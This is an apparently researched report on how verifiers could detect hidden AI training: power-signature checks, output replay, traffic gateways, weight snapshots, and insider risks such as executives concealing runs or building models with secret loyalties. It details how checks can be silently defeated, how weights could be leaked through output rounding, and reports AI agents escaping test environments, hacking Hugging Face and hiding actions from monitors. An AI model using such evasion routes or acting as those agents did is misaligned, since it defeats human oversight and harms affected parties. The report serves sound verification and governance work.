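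With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows in every type of disguise, although it was built without any examples of training. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a separate day of recordings, set to raise an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold. That day contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The check caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

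The 99.9 percent figure comes from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method, so the 188 episodes are the better test. But all 188 used the disguise in which training and inference alternate. In 47 of these episodes the alarm was already on at the start, so the median delay excludes them.

The false-alarm figure is much less informative. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, and ran only decode in that time. The check raised no alarms during that half-hour, but Kimpson calculates that a test this short can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would be too many to investigate at a large site, since 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 every hour. A verifier might have to monitor a small sample of chips, or respond only when many connected chips raised alarms together.

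### Does it beat a classifier?

Kimpson ran classifiers built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design on the same recordings. The table compares them on the hidden run that most closely resembled declared work, in which training ran alongside inference.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden-training windows caught | Declared decode wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signature check** | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
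| **Classifier with other disguises** | Declared work, training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% |
| **Classifier without disguises** | Declared work, training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| **Classifier from separate recordings** | Other training, inference and non-AI work on the same GPU | 0.6% | 0% |

A classifier trained on the declared work did almost as well as the signature check. It also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half-hour of decode, and its detection rate fell to 76 percent on one run with irregular timing. The classifier trained on separate recordings missed nearly all of the hidden run. In this experiment, familiarity with the declared work seems to have mattered more than the type of detector. Kimpson cautions that the separate recordings differed in several ways, so the last row doesn't show that signature checks are better in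 general.

He found a similar problem with two classifiers trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's published data. The one trained on ordinary work missed the hidden run completely. The other, which was also trained on disguised training, caught the run but labelled every window of declared prefill as training, so a company that serves customers from dedicated prefill machines could not accept it.

Kimpson didn't record LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that gave the earlier classifiers the most trouble. In principle a signature check should flag it, because the chip is doing something the operator never declared. It's uncertain whether the check would work in practice, because the margin was already thin in the runs Kimpson did record. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest-scoring window of the hardest hidden run scored 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold,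 the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641.

None of the disguises adapted to the detector either. An operator who could test disguises against the check might find one that crosses that narrow margin and passes. The experiment also leaves open how a reference would grow at a company that had to record dozens of models under changing load, and whether one GPU's current would look the same in a large cluster.

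### Loud and silent failures

The reference defines what counts as normal, so mistakes in it can defeat the whole check. Inspectors might, for example, forget to record one of the declared workloads. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged every window of prefill. With only decode in the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Such a check is useless, but the problem is obvious, and Kimpson calls this a loud failure.

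In a silent failure, the check misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. An honest mistake can cause one. Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle recordings. The forest gave the unfamiliar idle recordings high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below that, so the check missed all 188 episodes. It also raised as few alarms on declared work as the complete version did.

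An operator could produce the same result deliberately by training while the inspectors made their recordings. Once training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold, the check caught none of the hardest hidden run. The check stopped flagging full fine-tuning, though it still flagged LoRA, once training made up 7 percent of the recordings used to build the forest.

A verifier can look for silent failures in the check by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the check flags it. This would have exposed the honest mistake, because the faulty check flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training windows instead of all of them. It would not have exposed the contaminated threshold, because ordinary training scores so high that the check still flagged more than 99 percent of it while missing the hidden run entirely. To be a useful test, the known training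 has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The verifier therefore still has to imagine likely disguises to test the check, even though building it doesn't require them.

The inspectors also need to be sure that no training takes place while they record, and they need recordings from several days. A reference made from a few minutes of one decode run flagged 29 percent of decode on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors can compare a weapon with a template but must first establish that the template is authentic.

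An alarm shows only that the chip was doing something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time, and an unscheduled maintenance job might do the same. The check also flagged every window of a training run that threw away its weight updates. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

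### Re-running a sample

A signature check compares electrical behaviour, which several different jobs might share. Replay compares the results of the computation itself. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes the basic procedure:

1. Devices on the network cables record everything that enters and leaves each server or rack.
2. The company declares the program, including the model's weights, that turned each input into its output.
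3. The verifier picks some of these input-output pairs at random.
4. A separate machine runs the declared program on the recorded inputs, and the verifier checks that the outputs match.

The company must not know in advance which computations the verifier will pick, and it must not be able to change a record afterwards. It can meet the second condition by giving the verifier a hash of each record when the record is made.

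A small sample can be enough. If the verifier re-runs each computation with probability p, and m of the company's records are false, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If p is 0.1 percent and a company has falsified 1,000 computations, the verifier has a 63 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 5,000 false computations, the chance rises to 99.3 percent. The same formula works when the verifier fixes the number of checks instead. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total.

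A frontier run would leave far more than 5,000 false records. Suppose the company recorded the illustrative run of 10^26 operations as serving, with one record for each second of each GPU's time. The run's 2.9 million GPU-days would need about 250 billion false records. A verifier who re-ran one in every billion records would expect to pick about 250 false ones.

These odds apply only if the records are false. If a company did all the serving it declared and trained a model on the leftover capacity, every replay would match. The verifier has to check separately that the declared work accounts for the machines' time, for instance by adding up the GPU-hours it should have needed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding target of accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation. Its author knew of no robust demonstration of this, and even 95 percent would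 barely be enough at the largest sites. Five percent of three months at Colossus 2 is about 2.5 million chip-days, not much less than the illustrative run needs.

### Recording the traffic

Somebody also has to make the recordings, and neither side has much reason to trust a device built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure gateway that would handle all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

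The gateway receives decrypted traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely, using random numbers that the company and the verifier generate jointly, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Both steps remove places to hide a message. The gateway also hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the company stores the contents. If the verifier later picks a hash, the company must supply the matching data to a secure facility for replay.

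An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, lets the company watch the line to the verifier and confirm that it carries only hashes. Other splitters let each side check the other's equipment, so they don't need to agree on a single trusted processor.

The gateway would make it harder to get the finished model out of the data centre, but it would not prevent hidden training inside. If the company kept the model there and used it to answer customers, the answers would not match a replay that used the declared model.

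Replay would still let small leaks through. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it currently tolerates enough error for a dishonest operator to hide about 0.1 bits in each output token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case that assumes full use of the cluster and complete control over its outputs. They estimate that an operator could send much less by faking hardware failures, about one kilobit a day.

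Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026. They think a demonstration would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The design doesn't limit hidden information coming in, and it assumes the data centre has no other connection to the outside. A company with its own buildings and staff would have many opportunities to carry a disk through the door, so the gateway also depends on physical inspection.

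### Getting the same answer twice

Replay is complicated because a model often gives different outputs for the same input, even when the operator turns off the random choice of tokens. Chips round their results after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests share a batch.

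*BlockLock* (2026) shows how rounding changed the output of an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. At the 280th token, rounding lowered one candidate's score from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another candidate ahead and changed the rest of the text. In tests of batching, an ordinary method produced matching outputs in only 52.59 percent of comparisons, while keeping the batches in a fixed shape produced matching outputs in all of them.

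Operators can avoid the variation with deterministic software, which always performs the arithmetic in the same order. This can slow the model, and a company that serves millions of customers would resist a large slowdown. But the slowdown may be small. Cankaya and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which uses deterministic software for a large production model and reports minimal loss of performance.

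Another approach is to keep the fast software and record how it ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs can be reproduced exactly on Nvidia hardware without slower settings, as long as the software avoids one class of operations whose order is unpredictable. The operator must log details such as the GPU model and the batch size at every step. The verifier could use a slow software imitation of the GPU, because it would re-run only a few outputs.

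The rounding differences then become evidence of how busy the chip was. If an operator claims to have run full batches but ran small ones and used the spare capacity for something else, the outputs may not match the claim. Software that gives identical results for every batch size makes outputs easier to reproduce but removes this evidence.

If exact reproduction isn't possible, a verifier can test whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. *DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to distinguish ordinary numerical noise from a different model, number format or sampling setting. Tolerating small differences leaves some room to hide information in them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that prototypes would let about 1 percent of output traffic escape verification, and recommends getting this below 0.01 percent before relying on replay alone.

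### When the program itself is training

A matching output proves that the declared program would produce it, but not that the program was inference. A training step is also a program, and if its arithmetic is deterministic, anyone with the same weights, optimizer state and text can reproduce the updated weights exactly.

If the verifier can read the program, it can keep a list of approved models and code and reject anything else. But the company may not want an outsider to see its code, and the outsider may not recognise a new training algorithm in it. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes avoiding both problems by dividing the traffic into pieces and limiting the size of each piece's input, the size of its output and the amount of computation that connects them. The model's weights and code are fixed in advance and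 don't count as input.

Inference fits such limits easily, as the report's trillion-parameter example shows at 4 bytes per token:

| Piece of work | Input besides the fixed model | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| **An answer that uses a million tokens** | 4 MB of text | 2 × 10^18 |
| **One step of the illustrative training run** | 40 MB of text and 16 TB of training state | 6 × 10^19 |
| **The whole training run** | 68 TB of text | 10^26 |

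As a single piece, the whole run would take 50 million times as much computation as the answer. Smaller pieces need less computation, but each has to start with the training state from the previous piece and pass on a new state of the same size. That state is 4 million times the size of the answer's input.

The proposal's central claim is that a data centre could not pass these checks while carrying out a frontier run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them. This claim covers all possible algorithms, so it needs a much stronger argument than a test on today's methods. The gap is large enough to make the claim plausible for training from scratch. The gap is smaller for LoRA, whose training state may take up only a few gigabytes, and a company whose models handle long videos might legitimately need higher limits.

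### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an output came from a fixed, approved model, without revealing the model's weights. Anyone can check this mathematical proof, so the verifier wouldn't need a trusted machine to replay the computation.

The obstacle is the amount of computation such proofs require. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) notes that recent assessments of AI governance consider them promising but impractical at frontier scale. The paper disagrees and argues that better methods could make training itself verifiable this way, but it does not show that anyone can yet produce such a proof for a frontier run.

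Sampling makes even proofs that need a lot of computing look more practical. Suppose proving a token takes a million times as much computing as generating it, and a company sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs. It could prove one token in every billion. The 200,000-GPU cluster above generates a billion tokens in 2.5 seconds, so if all its records were false, the verifier would expect to pick a false one within seconds.

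If each proof has to cover all the text that came before the token, and that text is 10,000 tokens long, the company could prove only one token in 10 trillion, or about one every seven hours. That might still be enough to catch a month-long run, but it would miss much shorter ones. A proof also covers only the computation it describes, so the verifier still needs some way to rule out other work on the same chips.

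### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's scheme would log hashed snapshots of the weights, which change during training. On a cluster that serves one model, every snapshot should match that model. If the weights change a little from one snapshot to the next, the cluster is training.

For a declared training run, the verifier would re-run a stretch of training between two snapshots. *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact replay is difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed, so it compares the gradients from both runs and allows for the differences that hardware produces even in an honest run. Other training checks measure only how far apart the two runs' weights are at the end of the stretch, which reveals less about how training produced them.

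Re-running even a short stretch in full may take a lot of compute when the model is very large. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), divides the model into blocks of layers and stores hashes of the numbers that pass between them. The verifier can then use a secure enclave to re-run only a few chosen layers and steps. The system checks the stored numbers against their hashes before it checks the computation, since a correct calculation from altered data would prove nothing. AFTUNE is designed to let customers check a company that fine-tunes a model for them, so it assumes that the customer knows about the job.

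Shavit's scheme goes further because the chip's firmware would take the snapshots regardless of what was in the job records. But if the company can change the firmware, or prevent it from reading part of the memory, the snapshots will show only what the company wants an inspector to see.

Snapshots could also help verify where each job's weights came from, which the search for split runs depends on. The records might list a piece of a frontier run as an experiment that started from random weights. But its first snapshot would contain a partly trained model, and a replay from the declared starting point would not reproduce the second snapshot.

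### Which cover stories would fail

The next table shows how these checks would apply to the cover stories in principle. Nobody has tested the checks together at a frontier company.

| What the records show | Signature check | Replay of outputs | Weight snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer serving, but the chips are training** | Should raise an alarm if the reference is clean | Finds outputs that the declared model didn't produce | Show changing weights |
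| **An evaluation sweep, but the chips are training** | As for serving, with recordings of the tests | Finds transcripts that don't match | Show weights that match no declared model |
| **Data generation, but the chips are training** | As for serving | Finds missing or false text | Show changing weights |
| **Small experiments that belong to one large run** | Little help, because the reference includes training | Each job may match on its own | Can show that one job continued another |
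| **Genuine data generation for an undeclared training run** | No alarm | Outputs match | Weights stay fixed |

Serving is probably the easiest cover story to check, because the model is fixed and most of the work repeats. Evaluation changes more often. A new test might need a new recording before a signature check could recognise it. If researchers add tests every day, inspectors may fall behind or start accepting recordings they haven't witnessed. Replay works better for new tests because it needs only the model, the prompt and the settings.

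In Kimpson's contamination test, the forest stopped detecting full fine-tuning once training made up 7 percent of the recordings it was trained on. At a site that declares small experiments, those recordings would legitimately include training, so the signature check could fail in the same way without anyone cheating. Replay and snapshots still work there, but the verifier has to check whether separate jobs form one larger run as well as confirm each job.

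The last row is the hardest to catch because the company has told the truth about everything the chips did. The current matches the recording, the declared model produced the text, and its weights never changed. Compartmentalization doesn't help either, because each answer is small and independent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a version in which declared machines generate rollouts while a small undeclared site updates the weights. It concludes that reinforcement learning could probably continue this way under the inference checks then available.

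A list of approved weights would make this harder for reinforcement learning. The generators need new versions of the model as it learns, so a replay with the approved version would not reproduce their outputs. The list would not expose synthetic data generation in this way, because one approved model can write the entire dataset.

If the company had to disclose a finished model's training data, an auditor could compare it with the gateway's hashes of generated text, which might show that the model was trained on that text. But a hash matches only an exact copy, and companies routinely filter and reformat generated text before they train on it. If the learner is in the same data centre as the generators, the text may never pass through the gateway.

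## What changes inside a company where training is routine

Proposals for verifying treaties assume that a whole company or government wants to hide a run from outsiders. At a frontier company, a few people might want to hide one from their colleagues. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes two possible goals for such a group. One is a model with a secret loyalty, which appears to follow the law and the company's rules but serves one person's interests. The other is exclusive access to a system more powerful than anyone else has. Forethought regards both as risks from AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The group might also have a more ordinary motive, such as continuing training that the company has publicly paused.

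These aims need very different amounts of computation. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, which 256 H100s could finish in about 16 hours. It's unclear whether that would instil a lasting loyalty, but the job is about 17,000 times smaller than the illustrative run of 10^26 operations. An insider might not need a separate job, because altered data in a declared run could have the same effect. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors examine a model's training data and code as well as the model itself.

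Someone who wants exclusive access to a model doesn't always need to train one. They could keep a private copy of a declared model from before the company added its safeguards. A hidden frontier run makes sense mainly for someone who wants a model stronger than any the company has trained openly.

Such a run would normally need many engineers, any of whom might report it. Forethought expects this protection to weaken as AI systems take over the engineering. A chief executive could then order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model without any other human knowing.

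### How the task differs from verifying a treaty

Treaty inspectors have to consider that every record might be false. Inside a company, most staff are presumably honest, and many can already see some of the records.

But employees have less authority than inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. A safety researcher whose manager keeps her out of a project can't draw the same conclusion, because companies routinely restrict projects to protect trade secrets.

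In a company that routinely trains models, detecting training is suspicious only on a cluster reserved for other work. On a research cluster, two jobs could run identical code on identical chips, one with the research director's approval and one without, and every physical reading would be the same. An auditor therefore needs to know which model each job is training, for whom, and who approved the job.

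### False alarms across a fleet

Even on machines reserved for inference, the published error rates would produce many false alarms. If a company had 100,000 chips running only inference, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 3,060 of them in every 30-second window, based on the 3.06 percent false-alarm rate they measured. A day has 2,880 such windows, so the company would get about 8.8 million false flags a day, or about 53 million with five-second windows.

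Waiting until the same chip has set off several alarms helps less than one might hope, because the classifier may keep making the same mistake about the same job. The usual formula for the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the mistakes in any two windows. An hour has 120 windows. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about nine independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, they are worth two. The true value for customer serving is unknown, because the study had no recordings of a server handling many users at once.

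The flagged chips may also share an explanation. If all 3,060 belonged to one pool of prefill servers, an investigator could clear them together and set the software to ignore that pool in future. The pool would then be a good place to hide a later training job.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability of training, so its user can choose the threshold for an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider would. A company with 100,000 chips would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent to get only one false flag per window. The study is far too small to establish a rate that low. It included 537 runs that weren't training, and even if the classifier had flagged none of them, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 3/537, or 0.56 percent, which is about 560 chips in 100,000.

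A frontier run might still be visible in the total number of flags. Take the company with a million chips, half of them recorded as serving customers. If all of that half were really serving, about 15,300 chips would be flagged in each window. If 100,000 of them were secretly training, and the classifier caught only 43 percent of those, the number would rise to about 55,000. An increase from 3 to 11 percent of the chips recorded as serving should attract attention if it lasts a month, even if no single flag is strong evidence.

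That change could also have an innocent cause, such as the company moving 40,000 chips to a kind of prefill that the classifier always mistakes for training. This approach would not help find the small fine-tuning job either. Its 256 chips would add about 100 flags to the usual 15,300, which is less than the normal random variation even if every chip's errors were independent.

### Who controls the records

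An auditor has to use the company's own systems to find out whose job a chip is running. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes measures to protect its model weights. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024), which summarizes OpenAI's account, the infrastructure used Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning jobs to machines, and gave employees access based on their roles. Such controls make theft harder, but they can also keep colleagues from seeing a project.

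Public accounts of this kind don't establish who could change which records at a frontier company, so the following assessment is an inference from how large computing clusters usually work.

The job scheduler is the most convenient place to look, because it lists each job's name, owner, chips and running time. An infrastructure team normally runs it, and it is also the easiest record to falsify. In Kubernetes, an administrator can put jobs in a separate partition, limit who can list them, and edit the labels that describe them. Kubernetes can log these changes, but the log is useful only if the administrators have switched it on and can't alter it afterwards.

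The telemetry database holds readings from each chip, which a reliability team uses to find faulty hardware. Its administrators could restrict access by project. They could also falsify the readings, but often wouldn't have to, because a chip reports its power draw and temperature but not the purpose of its work. The database probably copies the job's name from the scheduler, along with any false label. Deleting the readings would be riskier, because the people who repair the machines would notice a gap covering 100,000 chips.

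Network equipment records how much data passes between machines, however their jobs are labelled in the scheduler. If the job records list 100 separate experiments, regular exchanges of data among all 100 would contradict them. Network engineers usually manage this equipment, or the cloud provider may in a rented data centre, so a few people with administrator rights over the scheduler might be unable to change the traffic counts. But the engineers watch for congestion and faults, and would have no particular reason to compare the traffic with a list of experiments.

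Checkpoint storage can reveal which job produced a model and which job continued it. A storage team usually manages the system, but restricted folders are normal because weights are among a company's most valuable secrets. A hidden run also might not take up much space. If it saved a 12 TB checkpoint every hour for 29 days, it would fill more than 8,000 TB by keeping them all, but only 24 TB by keeping the latest two. Administrators could rename or encrypt the files, but they would also have to alter the access logs to hide which jobs had read them.

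Facility power records are the hardest of these for a small group to change, because the electricity supplier, landlord or cloud provider usually has its own meter. At the 850 watts per chip that Kimpson and colleagues assumed, the chips in the illustrative run would draw 85 megawatts and use about 59 gigawatt-hours over 29 days. The electricity bill would be inconsistent with scheduler records that listed those chips as idle, but not with records that listed them as serving customers.

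Someone who controls only the scheduler can mislabel a run, but would probably need help from several teams to hide it from a person who compares all five records. A senior executive can more simply declare the project confidential and order each team to restrict its records, without asking anyone to falsify them. Many employees would then know that a large run existed but not what it was for. Forethought wants security measures that work even against senior executives, and recommends that companies share information about how they use their computing power.

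The company's monitoring of its models' behaviour could provide another record. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that checks every token the monitored models generate and sends suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference it covers.

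This system looks for misbehaving models, not employees with an undeclared project. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. The rule can therefore apply only after somebody knows that a model exists and has judged its abilities. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and internal use, and didn't cover all inference and training with tools.

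Outside reviewers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

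### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer and autumn of 2026 after its AI agents got out of restricted test environments. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a research model gained limited internet access. Each pause applied to particular kinds of work, so outsiders could confirm it only if they could tell that work from other work.

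| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or soon resumed |
|---|---|---|
| **July, after the Hugging Face attack** | Frontier-model inference on research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Code execution through a more limited route, then other jobs one at a time |
| **Announced on 18 August** | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
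| **September, for 11 days** | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | Tests in which AI agents tried to break out of the research environment |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued during the August pause. OpenAI kept running inference for customers but stopped some inference on its research clusters, so the technology site tbreak was only partly right to describe the pause as covering training, not inference.

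A power meter would have been little help in August. Smaller training runs could still produce a regular pattern in power use, and the company could have given the idle chips other work. The phrase "intended for deployment" also describes a purpose, which a meter can't measure. If researchers had continued a paused run and called it a safety experiment, an outsider would have needed to see the job's files, and probably know something about the company's plans, to detect it.

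The September pause was broader, but OpenAI apparently used a lot of computing during it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models for large-scale tests of its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this testing came before training resumed on 1 October. An observer who saw busy research chips in late September would have had to tell these tests apart from the inference that OpenAI had paused.

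OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed the training was still paused.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke either training pause, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the pauses. Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reported.

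An evaluator with access to the checkpoints could have confirmed part of a pause. If OpenAI had supplied a hash of a run's latest checkpoint on the first day of the pause, and later shown that training restarted from the same file, the evaluator would have known that the declared run made no progress in between. Someone could still have trained a copy under another name, and ruling that out would have required an account of the other jobs.

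### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Such evaluators could compare the company's records, depending on which ones they are allowed to see.

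On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cites information about compute and training as an example of what it can't share publicly, and says it gives evaluators deep access instead. This suggests that METR may be able to learn how the company uses its chips. It is unclear whether METR can search scheduler logs or only ask for summaries.

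OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of resources that assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The list doesn't include scheduler logs, chip inventories or power records, though it may not be complete.

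METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms that let METR choose its own priorities within that run and sample its checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. This is a good way to study a run OpenAI has disclosed, but METR could examine that run thoroughly and never learn of a larger secret run, if there were one. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

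Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Some of the same tests might reveal a model with a secret loyalty, meaning one that works for a hidden purpose. The project doesn't cover a model that an executive hides entirely. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

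The restrictions on conversations matter more for finding a hidden run. An employee who suspected one might want to tell an evaluator in confidence, but Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on the company's approved list. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss missing chips or an unexplained project. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

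Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so the limits will at least be visible.

Another of its terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a secretly trained model would almost certainly be one of those. Transluce could still report what it found to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. That would be a safeguard against executives hiding a run from the board, but the public might hear nothing about the run.

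Companies also want to protect trade secrets. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. The size and timing of training runs are likely to be contentious in such negotiations, because competitors would be as interested in them as auditors would.

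Access alone also doesn't ensure that the records are complete. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, though they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. An evaluator looking for an undeclared run would also need a way to spot gaps, such as comparing the job list with a complete chip inventory and the cloud provider's own usage records.
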